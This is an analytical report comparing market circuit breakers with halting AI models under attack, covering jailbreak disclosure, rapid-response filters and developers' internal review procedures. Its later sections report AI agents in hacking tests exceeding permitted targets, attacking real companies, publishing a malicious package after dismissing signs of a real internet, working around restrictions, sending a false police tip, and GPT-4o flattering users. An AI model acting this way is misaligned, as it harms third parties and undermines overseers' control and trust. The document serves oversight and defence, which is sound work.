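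China's market-wide circuit breakers were in force for four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market fell far enough to trigger both halts on the first afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% minutes after trading resumed. The authorities dropped the scheme that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed how prices adjusted to new information, and added to volatility.

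The small gap between 5% and 7% was an avoidable mistake. After the 1997 halts, American exchanges had already concluded that two triggers set close together may add to selling, because traders returning after the first halt know the second one could shut them out for the day.

The American halts had their hardest test in March 2020, when the coronavirus spread.

| Date | S&P 500 down 7% at | Lowest point | Close |
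|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, faster than any committee could have acted and before most of the shares in the index had traded on their home exchange. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market and done no harm. But the group consisted of the exchanges that run the system and firms that trade on it, and nobody knows how the market would have behaved without the halts. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor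 at MIT, says the market would probably have been fine without them, having seen no obvious signs that it was malfunctioning beforehand.

CME, the futures exchange, did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during the delays. An oversight body would have the same weakness if its halt order reached one company automatically and another by email.

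Most large falls since then have not halted US trading. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index lost about 5% on 5 November 2026. The S&P 500 fell less, so the 7% rule didn't apply.

By contrast, South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, had triggered its circuit breaker at least eight times in 2026 by the end of 29 July, including on both 28 and 29 July. *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) counts the 29 July halt as the eighth. Under the rule, an 8% fall that lasts more than a minute stops trading for 20 minutes, and a ten-minute auction follows (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Both the KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq were halted on 15 October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026).

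Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which briefly restricts computerised program trading. The KOSPI had triggered it 43 times in 2026 by 30 July, more than once a week, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) cites industry officials who say that prices often kept falling until the full halt came. That may only mean that the news on those days was very bad. Still, a warning that comes every week becomes routine and gives traders little reason to stop and think.

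### Why an approaching halt can speed up a fall

The "magnet effect" is the theory that a nearby halt draws prices towards it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that people trade sooner than they otherwise would if they fear a halt will lock them in, and that their trades make the halt more likely.

Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today. Selling in a hurry costs it an extra $500, and a halt would cost it $5,000 on average, so it will sell at once if the chance of a halt is above 10%. Its sale lowers the price a little, which may raise the chance to 12%, enough to persuade a slightly more patient fund to sell too. An unlikely halt can therefore become likely without any new bad news.

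*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a trading halt with the same market without one. In the model, investors dislike holding shares they may be unable to sell, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers as the trigger gets closer. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that having a circuit breaker raises the chance that the market reaches its trigger.

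They also checked the model against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the trigger, trading volume rose, further sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that the approaching halt caused it, because bad news can both push a market towards a halt and make prices volatile. A magnet effect also doesn't make every halt harmful. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares out risk and how much is irrational speculation.

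The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect (prices being drawn toward a halt threshold) at the American levels. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell past 7% after trading resumed but never reached 13%. The first observation is weak evidence because it covers only one day. The second is weak because the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so it can't draw prices toward it after trading resumes, and because the index came within a percentage point of 13% on 16 March.

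Other evidence supports the theory. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares nearing their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within three percentage points of a market-wide halt. Few shares hit their ceilings, so the exact figure is unreliable.

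These findings suggest that the effect is real when the trigger is close to ordinary price movements, as in China, and weak or absent when it is far from them. Chen advises setting the trigger according to how much a market normally moves. He also thinks that a price level alone is a poor trigger, and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly.

### What carries over to attacks on AI

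Market halts work when there is a continuous public signal, a trigger agreed in advance, a single authority over all trading venues, little harm from a mistaken halt, and a procedure for resuming trading. These conditions hold only partly for attacks on AI models.

The largest difference between trading circuit breakers and automatic halts for AI is the signal that triggers them. Anyone can see the S&P 500, and a 7% fall is itself the event the rule addresses. A successful jailbreak looks like any other conversation from outside, and even the developer can only estimate from its monitoring how many attacks succeed. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues tested missed almost a quarter of successful attacks. A drop in detected attacks is also ambiguous, since the attackers may have given up or learned to avoid detection.

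Whoever runs an AI agent has continuous figures for what it does, such as how many messages it sends, how much money it spends and how many files it deletes. Limits on these figures resemble the checks that brokers must run on their orders, and proposals for circuit breakers on AI agents build on the same idea. Such a limit works the same way whether the cause is an attack or a bug. It caps the damage even from a class of attack that nobody has seen before, as long as the damage shows up in the figures. It would not stop a jailbreak that extracts one dangerous answer.

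For jailbreaks, a confirmed event could trigger the halt. CISA already sets patching deadlines using four yes-or-no questions, without continuous measurement. A developer and its regulator could similarly agree that a feature goes offline if two independent testers show that one jailbreak works on at least 75% of a fixed set of requests about biological weapons. Confirming this would take hours, which is much slower than a halt on an exchange but much faster than waiting for a monthly meeting. The 75% threshold would need regular revision, as the thresholds for American trading halts did, because each new model changes what counts as normal.

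A published trigger would also change behaviour before anyone reached it. An attacker with a working jailbreak would have reason to use it as much as possible before the halt, and a developer close to the limit would have reason to delay confirming reports. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, but a rule that relies on a company's own count should at least give someone else the power to check that count.

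The authority to halt AI models is divided among developers, much as the authority to halt trading was divided among exchanges when Accenture shares sold for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading, and sellers' orders went elsewhere. Similarly, if one developer suspends a model, someone who wants help with a weapon can try another company's model, or an open-weight model that nobody can suspend. Prompt injection is different because the attacker usually wants the data or accounts of particular users, so suspending the product those users rely on protects them even if every other product stays available.

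A mistaken 15-minute halt in share trading does most people little harm, since they can trade when the market reopens. Suspending an AI model may interrupt hospitals, call centres and software companies that have built their work around it, so a halt should cover as little as possible, such as one tool or one type of request. The harm from halting too late is also harder to undo than in markets. After the halts of March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through too late, but a developer can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

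Reopening is harder for an AI model than for an exchange. A pause in trading helps by itself, because buyers arrive and an auction sets a new price, but a flaw in an AI model is just as easy to exploit after 15 minutes or a week if nobody has worked on it. A halt that expires on a timer would let the attackers back in, and one without an end date could quietly become a permanent ban. The rule therefore has to state what would end the halt, for example that the original attack and a set of new variants have all failed against the corrected system, and who runs that test. Exchanges and their data services rehearse halts and reopenings together four times a year. A 2019 rehearsal revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for opening on the morning after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month that circuit breakers halted trading four times.

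## Can a flaw in an AI model be reported and fixed like a software bug?

A flaw in an AI model can be reported much like a software bug, but it is harder to fix. A researcher can describe a jailbreak to the developer, who can usually block it. However, the block rarely stops every attack of the same kind. It also doesn't protect other developers' models with the same weakness, or copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

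### No faulty line to correct

When programmers fix an ordinary bug, they find the lines of code responsible, rewrite them, and usually add a test that fails if the bug comes back. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can rarely tell which ones make a jailbreak possible. The model learns when to refuse from examples, so it may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another.

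Jailbreaks are also less consistent than most software exploits. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times before closing the report will see it fail every time, and wrongly reject the report, in about a third of cases. Confirming a fix takes far more tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts still succeed, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes, and the result applies only to the kinds of attempt tested.

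Software products often share a flaw because they share code, and one patch to that code can fix all of them. Models from different developers can share a flaw without sharing any code, probably because the developers train them on similar data in similar ways. 0DIN (2026), a bug bounty programme for AI models, lists a single jailbreak against twelve models from six developers (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral), and each developer has to make its own fix.

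### The available fixes and their speed

A developer that runs its own model as an online service has four main ways to respond to an attack. The times below are estimates based on the work involved, because little public evidence exists on how long developers take.

| Fix | Likely time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block the accounts that use the attack | Minutes to hours | Other people who have the attack, and attackers who open new accounts |
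| Update the filters on inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Variants that the filter misses |
| Train the model on the attack | Weeks, often until the next version | Attack classes missing from the training |
| Withdraw a feature or the whole model | Minutes to hours, once someone decides | Little on that service, but legitimate users lose it too |

Filters are quicker to change than the model because they are usually separate, smaller programs. A developer can retrain a filter overnight without changing the model, though the developer must still check that the new filter lets ordinary questions through. Retraining the model can give broader protection, as OpenAI's use of GPT-Red did, but it may alter behaviour unrelated to the attack, so the developer has to test everything again.

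Switching off an AI agent is fast once someone notices the problem. In July 2026, during hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), some AI agents went beyond their permitted targets and used real online services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI took three days to detect the activity, contained it within about an hour of detecting it, and told OpenAI six days after detecting it.

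Withdrawing a whole model is much more disruptive than filtering out one jailbreak. In June 2026, after someone found a jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A filter would have affected far fewer people, but nobody could have been certain on the first day that it would keep blocking the jailbreak.

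### Rapid response from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) wrote the best-known study of quick fixes for jailbreaks, *Rapid Response*. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers stop counting on a perfect defence and instead watch for new jailbreaks, blocking each class after seeing a few examples.

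The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took six known jailbreak methods and collected successful examples of each.
2. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the examples for each method, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless questions from real users, to adapt five kinds of defence.
4. They tested each defence on new attacks that used the same methods, and on altered versions of the methods that it had never seen.

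The best defence was a filter, a small language model that the researchers retrained to recognise the imitations. With just one example of each method, it cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered versions by more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. Much of the improvement came from training on the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks across both tests still got through, compared with 1.3% when the filter trained on the full set.

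The smaller factor matters more in practice, because attackers will alter an attack that a filter blocks. If a method worked 60% of the time before the fix, a fifteenfold cut means altered versions work 4% of the time. An attacker who makes 50 independent tries then has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the developer blocks the account after ten tries, the chance drops to about a third. Filters and account blocks therefore work much better together than separately.

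"Rapid" in this study refers to the number of examples the defence needs. Peng and colleagues did not measure how long a company would take to notice an attack and then retrain, test and release its filter. They also chose their altered attacks in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it. The automated attackers of 2026, which revise their attempts based on the target's replies, are a harder test than anything in the experiment.

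The method also depends on detecting a jailbreak after it has worked, so at least one attacker gets an answer. Peng and colleagues accept that this may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, since the developer has time to step in before the attacker finishes.

### A jailbreak that outlived its model

Rapid response can't help if a developer doesn't act on published jailbreaks. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. The model refused every dangerous request that the testers made plainly. The testers then added an unaltered jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort.

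Two other attacks took the testers 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter at any time, so the open weights don't explain why the old jailbreak still worked there. An outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek had tried to fix it and failed, or had never tried. Either way, the company could have caught the problem by rerunning the tests for old bugs on each new version, as is standard in software development. A developer that keeps a collection of known jailbreaks can automatically try all of them on a new model before releasing it.

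DeepSeek can protect its own service, and other companies that host the model can add filters, but because the weights are open, anyone can run a private copy without them. Releasing a later version with better training doesn't solve this, because attackers can keep using the old one. The flaw can be exploited in those copies indefinitely, so the developer has to find such flaws before release.

FAR.AI's policy reflects this difference. The organization tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely so that other companies and policymakers can account for them. Sharing widely is reasonable for a jailbreak already on social media, since attackers learn little from the warning, but it would be a harder choice for an attack that only FAR.AI knew about.

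### One issue at four developers

A second case from 2026 shows how information spreads when several developers have the same problem. The fault was in a test rather than in a model, which made it much easier to fix than a jailbreak. Irregular, a security company, tests how well unreleased models can hack. The models have to find hidden information in the network of a made-up company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one scenario, the made-up company's name matched a real web address, and models from several developers attacked the real site.

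Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the early dates, and Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) gives the date of Meta's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
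| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests and stops all hacking tests the same day |
| 24 July | It has found three incidents, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces its incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI announces its own |
| 5 August | Meta follows |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model broke into three companies in May |

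Private warnings went out quickly. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and said that all the relevant developers knew by late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The public did not get the full list for another seven weeks. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google spoke only after the press had the story, and had thought that the incidents did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*).

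The delay probably exposed nobody to the same fault, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company had resolved it before the first announcement. But the case is also good evidence that public disclosure helps. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had published its Hugging Face incident, and within three days of that announcement it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed them either.

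Anyone was unlikely to find these cases by chance. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security alarms were little help because the logs of a hacking test are full of intended attacks.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the separate announcements misled people. Four developers losing control of four models would be evidence about what AI can do, while one badly configured test is mostly a supplier management problem. An oversight body that opened a case for each announcement would have had four cases when one would have covered most of the work.

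One case would not have covered everything, though, because the models behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking, while a newer research model and Gemini stopped. Mythos 5 briefly suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Irregular could close the internet connection, but only Anthropic could train its models to stop sooner. If a report had named only one cause, nobody would have been responsible for fixing the other.

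### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Irregular could warn the other developers because they were its customers. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on six companies' models has no such connections. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer. They and 32 co-authors from universities, AI companies and security firms make proposals to address three gaps.

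The first gap is that researchers don't know what to put in a report. The proposed standard form includes the system and the time of the test, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw appears in a model's answers, the form should also include how often it occurs.

A jailbreak's success rate has to be measured over enough attempts to be informative. If a jailbreak works on 8 of 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. With 80 successes in 100, the range is about 71% to 87%, which still doesn't settle whether the jailbreak passes a threshold of 75%. Settling that takes roughly 300 attempts at the same success rate. A machine can easily run that many, but a volunteer may have her account blocked long before she reaches 300.

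The second gap is that researchers risk account blocks and lawsuits. Many developers' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could also rule out honest safety testing. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. They also want rewards for reports of safety problems, since many bounty programmes pay only for security flaws. The promise is a small burden for a developer, but the developer has to decide in advance which tests are acceptable, because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher.

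They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to fill the third gap, the lack of anyone to pass a report on. The center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and publish it after a delay. It would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time. A researcher reporting the jailbreak on 0DIN's list would write one report instead of six. CERT/CC already does similar work for software.

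A coordinator would also have its own queue of reports. Unless it grouped them by attack class before forwarding them, it would pass the backlog on to six companies at once. As with software flaws, each additional recipient could leak the details.

Seventeen months after the 2025 proposals, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They too want AI developers to adopt the norms of software security. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from this change but also has direct experience of reporting jailbreaks.

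iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's unconfirmed claims that a jailbreak still works on Anthropic's models and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. If a coordinator had recorded when it forwarded the report and when, if ever, the company replied, outsiders could at least check whether the company had responded.

### Publishing a flaw that has no full fix

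The strongest case for publishing software flaws is that users can install a patch and other defenders can learn from the details. With a jailbreak, the developer may have blocked the reported version while similar ones still work, so the details may help attackers more than anyone else. Longpre and Appel recognise that when many systems share a flaw, it is riskier to report it before all of them have a fix.

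Waiting for every developer to fix a flaw before publishing its details may delay publication indefinitely. If six developers each have an independent 90% chance of fixing a flaw by a deadline, the chance that all six do so is only 53%. 0DIN's list also includes open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a rule that kept the details secret until every copy was safe would keep them secret permanently. 0DIN gives 18 December 2025 as the disclosure date for that jailbreak and published its entry 204 days later, on 10 July 2026, a far longer delay than the deadlines now usual for software.

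A coordinator could instead disclose the flaw in two parts. On a fixed date, it would publicly name the affected models, the attack class and each developer's response, so that customers and regulators could judge the risk. It would give the working example only to developers and trusted testers, who could add it to their collections for testing new models. Madhavapeddy's experience with OCaml suggests that even a short description can help an attacker with a capable AI agent, so the public part would have to be vague about the method. Some secrecy would be lost, but more than one person will probably find a jailbreak that works on twelve models.

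### Disagreement about severity

Developers also need to decide which reports to handle first, and jailbreaks are hard to rank. In software, an expert can often say what an attacker gains from a flaw, such as full control of a server. An attacker's gain from a jailbreak depends on the model's knowledge, how many dangerous questions it will answer, and whether the answers are correct.

A universal jailbreak is much more serious than a one-off that gets a model to make one toxic remark. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. His team found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, although better safeguards had made them much harder to find.

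Even this distinction led to a dispute in June 2026. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the government's order "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government thought it serious enough to suspend access to two models. Both may have been right about the facts but weighed them differently, since a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if the one thing it unlocks is dangerous. But a company has an interest in calling a jailbreak narrow, and outsiders had no agreed scale for checking that claim.

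*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of an attack for four models. Cost is a more objective measure, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm, and it drops sharply once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, as the DeepSeek case showed. Ratings may also not reflect how widely a flaw spreads. 0DIN rated its jailbreak "low", which may be fair for the harm from a single answer, but the jailbreak affected six developers.

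CISA avoided much of this difficulty for software by replacing a general severity score with four questions. Testers might use a similar list for jailbreaks, checking whether the attack works on most of a fixed set of dangerous requests, whether an unskilled person could repeat it, whether it works on other developers' models, and whether the developer can still change every copy of the model. Two testers with the same evidence should usually give the same answers. They could still disagree about which requests belong in the set, but they could debate that before anyone found a jailbreak.

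## How can a developer's internal review board decide in time?

An internal review board can decide in time if it agrees beforehand which findings are urgent, lets one person on call restrict a model at once, and then meets to decide whether the restriction should stay. OpenAI adopted a similar procedure in August 2026 for models it trains and tests internally. For models already in public use, the leading developers have published much more about who approves a release than about how soon anyone must act after an attack is discovered.

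### Who decides at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risks. They judge whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research institute GovAI, notes that risk reports also have to explain why the company chose to proceed.

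The directors and the trust must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's advice, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding it. The directors can reverse a decision, and their Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

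Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls the governance section thin and objects to its reliance on internal judgement.

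| | Final decision | What starts a review | Published time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The regular risk report, or a model that is much more capable or risky than those already analysed | A report every 3–6 months; 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | A new or changed deployment that might reach a capability threshold, or evidence that safeguards are failing | A "fast track" for urgent risks, with no set time; a check every six months on whether to update model reports |
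| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum, for model releases | A model that reaches an "alert threshold" or gains important new abilities | A review of the framework at least once a year |

None of these limits sets a deadline for restricting a model under attack. Most of the triggers also concern what a model can do. A new jailbreak leaves the model's abilities unchanged but lets more people reach the dangerous ones, so a board that waits for a capability threshold may never review the jailbreak.

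OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a separate plan for safety incidents, from sorting reports by severity to containing the incident and looking for its root cause. It sets no time limits for these steps, except that OpenAI promises to meet legal reporting deadlines. The *Preparedness Framework* does suggest measuring how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. If OpenAI published a target for that time, outsiders could see whether it was keeping up.

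### What research ethics boards have learned about speed

Research institutions have used internal review for much longer than AI developers have. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most studies on people before they begin. Hall, Hanusa and colleagues timed the reviews of all 103 studies submitted to one hospital's board over about two years (*Time Required for Institutional Review Board Review at One Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, 2015). Studies that went to the full board took a median of 131 days to be approved.

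In expedited review, the board's chair or an experienced member reviews a lower-risk study alone, without a meeting. At this hospital that took a median of 85 days, only about a third less than full-board review, even though the studies were simpler. Meetings were evidently a small part of the delay. Hall and colleagues traced 80% of the extreme delays to researchers who were slow to answer the board's questions. A product team could also be slow to answer a developer's board, unless the restriction stays in place until the team replies.

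Under federal rules, the single reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one. This works because a study that hasn't started endangers nobody while it waits. An AI model under attack is already in use, so the person acting alone needs the opposite power, to stop something but not to release it. A closer precedent is the federal rule that researchers must get the board's consent before changing an approved study, except when the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

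The whole process went much faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the organisers of RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients, enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the plan. By mid-June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A four-month wait for approval would have delayed that finding until the autumn.

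The hurry also produced much weak research. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, found that only about 5% of the treatment groups they counted were in randomised trials large enough to give a reliable answer. Fast approval was only one cause, since funders and hospitals also failed to coordinate. But a board that quickly reviews one study at a time is unlikely to notice that a hundred others address the same question. Likewise, a developer that approves emergency filters one by one may not notice that together they block a whole field of legitimate chemistry.

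Covid-19 also produced a good example of a mistaken pause. On 25 May 2020 the World Health Organization announced that it had stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine in its own trial, after an article in *The Lancet* linked the drug to higher death rates. Other scientists soon doubted that the article's data were genuine. The organisation resumed that part of the trial on 3 June, and three of the article's authors retracted it the next day. Bad evidence had delayed recruitment for one drug by nine days. The delay was acceptable, since nobody could have known on the first day that the data were unreliable, and it was short because the reviewers quickly reconsidered their decision.

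### A procedure that doesn't wait for a meeting

A developer could combine these lessons in five rules:

1. The board agrees in writing which findings are urgent and which restriction each one calls for.
2. A named person on call can impose that restriction at once, at any hour, without asking the product team or the chief executive.
3. If the evidence is still unclear after a short, fixed time, the restriction takes effect.
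4. The full board meets within a fixed time, such as seven days, to lift, narrow or confirm it.
5. The person on call keeps a written record of what was known, when, and what would end the restriction.

OpenAI already does much of this inside its research systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that checks models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

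A central system introduced in November, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The whole sequence should therefore take little more than an hour. If the system fails, the models stop too, so an attacker can't keep them running by breaking it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger measure for tests. When a filter detects that a model is trying to break out of its test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is easier to justify in a test than in a product, because stopping a test by mistake inconveniences only the testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have not described an equivalent for public products.

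The reasoning about closing a website during PHP2Shell also shows when unclear evidence should lead to a restriction. Let *p* be the chance that a reported attack is real, *h* the harm it would do each day, and *c* the daily cost of the restriction to legitimate users. Restricting is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *h*

Suppose that suspending a feature costs users $20,000 a day and a real attack would do $200,000 of damage a day. The on-call person should suspend the feature if there is more than a 10% chance that the attack is real. A board deciding whether to withdraw the feature permanently would want much better evidence, but it can gather that evidence while the feature is off.

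The formula doesn't include the length of the review because both costs grow by the day, but a longer review still raises the total. A false alarm costs $140,000 if the board meets within a week and $560,000 if it takes four weeks, so the developer can afford frequent false alarms only if the board resolves them quickly.

The on-call person should also choose the effective restriction that least disrupts legitimate users. Blocking one account barely affects them, so even a 1% chance that the account is being misused may justify it, while withdrawing a whole model needs a much stronger case. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, recommends that developers make contingency plans in case pre-release checks fail. Those plans could include telling business customers in advance which features might be suspended, so that a hospital or call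 centre can arrange a fallback.

The person on call also needs to hear about problems. Anthropic's staff can report harmful uses of its services through an emergency alerting system. Developers need to practise stopping a model, or the procedure may fail the first time someone uses it. In April 2025, however, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming tests the model's defences, but it doesn't test whether the person on call has the right password to stop the model at night.

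A written record of a decision is most useful if it includes the reasons. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. A board could reopen a case automatically when one of those conditions occurs. For example, if it approved a model because a filter caught a certain class of attacks, it would review the model again on evidence that the filter no longer catches them.

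### Four cases

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI recounts that by Sunday its staff had enough evidence to act. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began returning users to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

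OpenAI responded quickly, and Sunday's change was a sensible interim measure. The mistake came before the release, when OpenAI went ahead because the formal tests and a user trial looked good, even though some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. Under a default of restriction, the testers' doubts would have delayed the update by a few days, with very little harm to users. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the test results look good.

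OpenAI handled Astra, a later model, more cautiously. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It confirmed the finding only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. If it had waited for confirmation, the model would have run for 25 days with less monitoring. The company says it has also treated other models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. A rule like this is easier to apply before a release, because no customers lose anything.

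A case at Anthropic shows when an on-call system doesn't help. The company's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described how its models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

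The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. But about two months passed before the company detected and reported the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Even if an on-call person had acted within 30 minutes of detection, the exposure would still have lasted about two months.

Anthropic had been much faster in July, when it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began to review them. But Anthropic says the models in those tests had run without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse by the public. Developers have good reasons to switch off filters when measuring what a model can do, but they could leave the monitoring on.

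After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was the right first step, because the incidents came from several kinds of work and the company could not be sure it had found them all. But some tests are less realistic without the internet, and Anthropic can now restore access one type of test at a time, as OpenAI did with its research systems after its models broke into Hugging Face.

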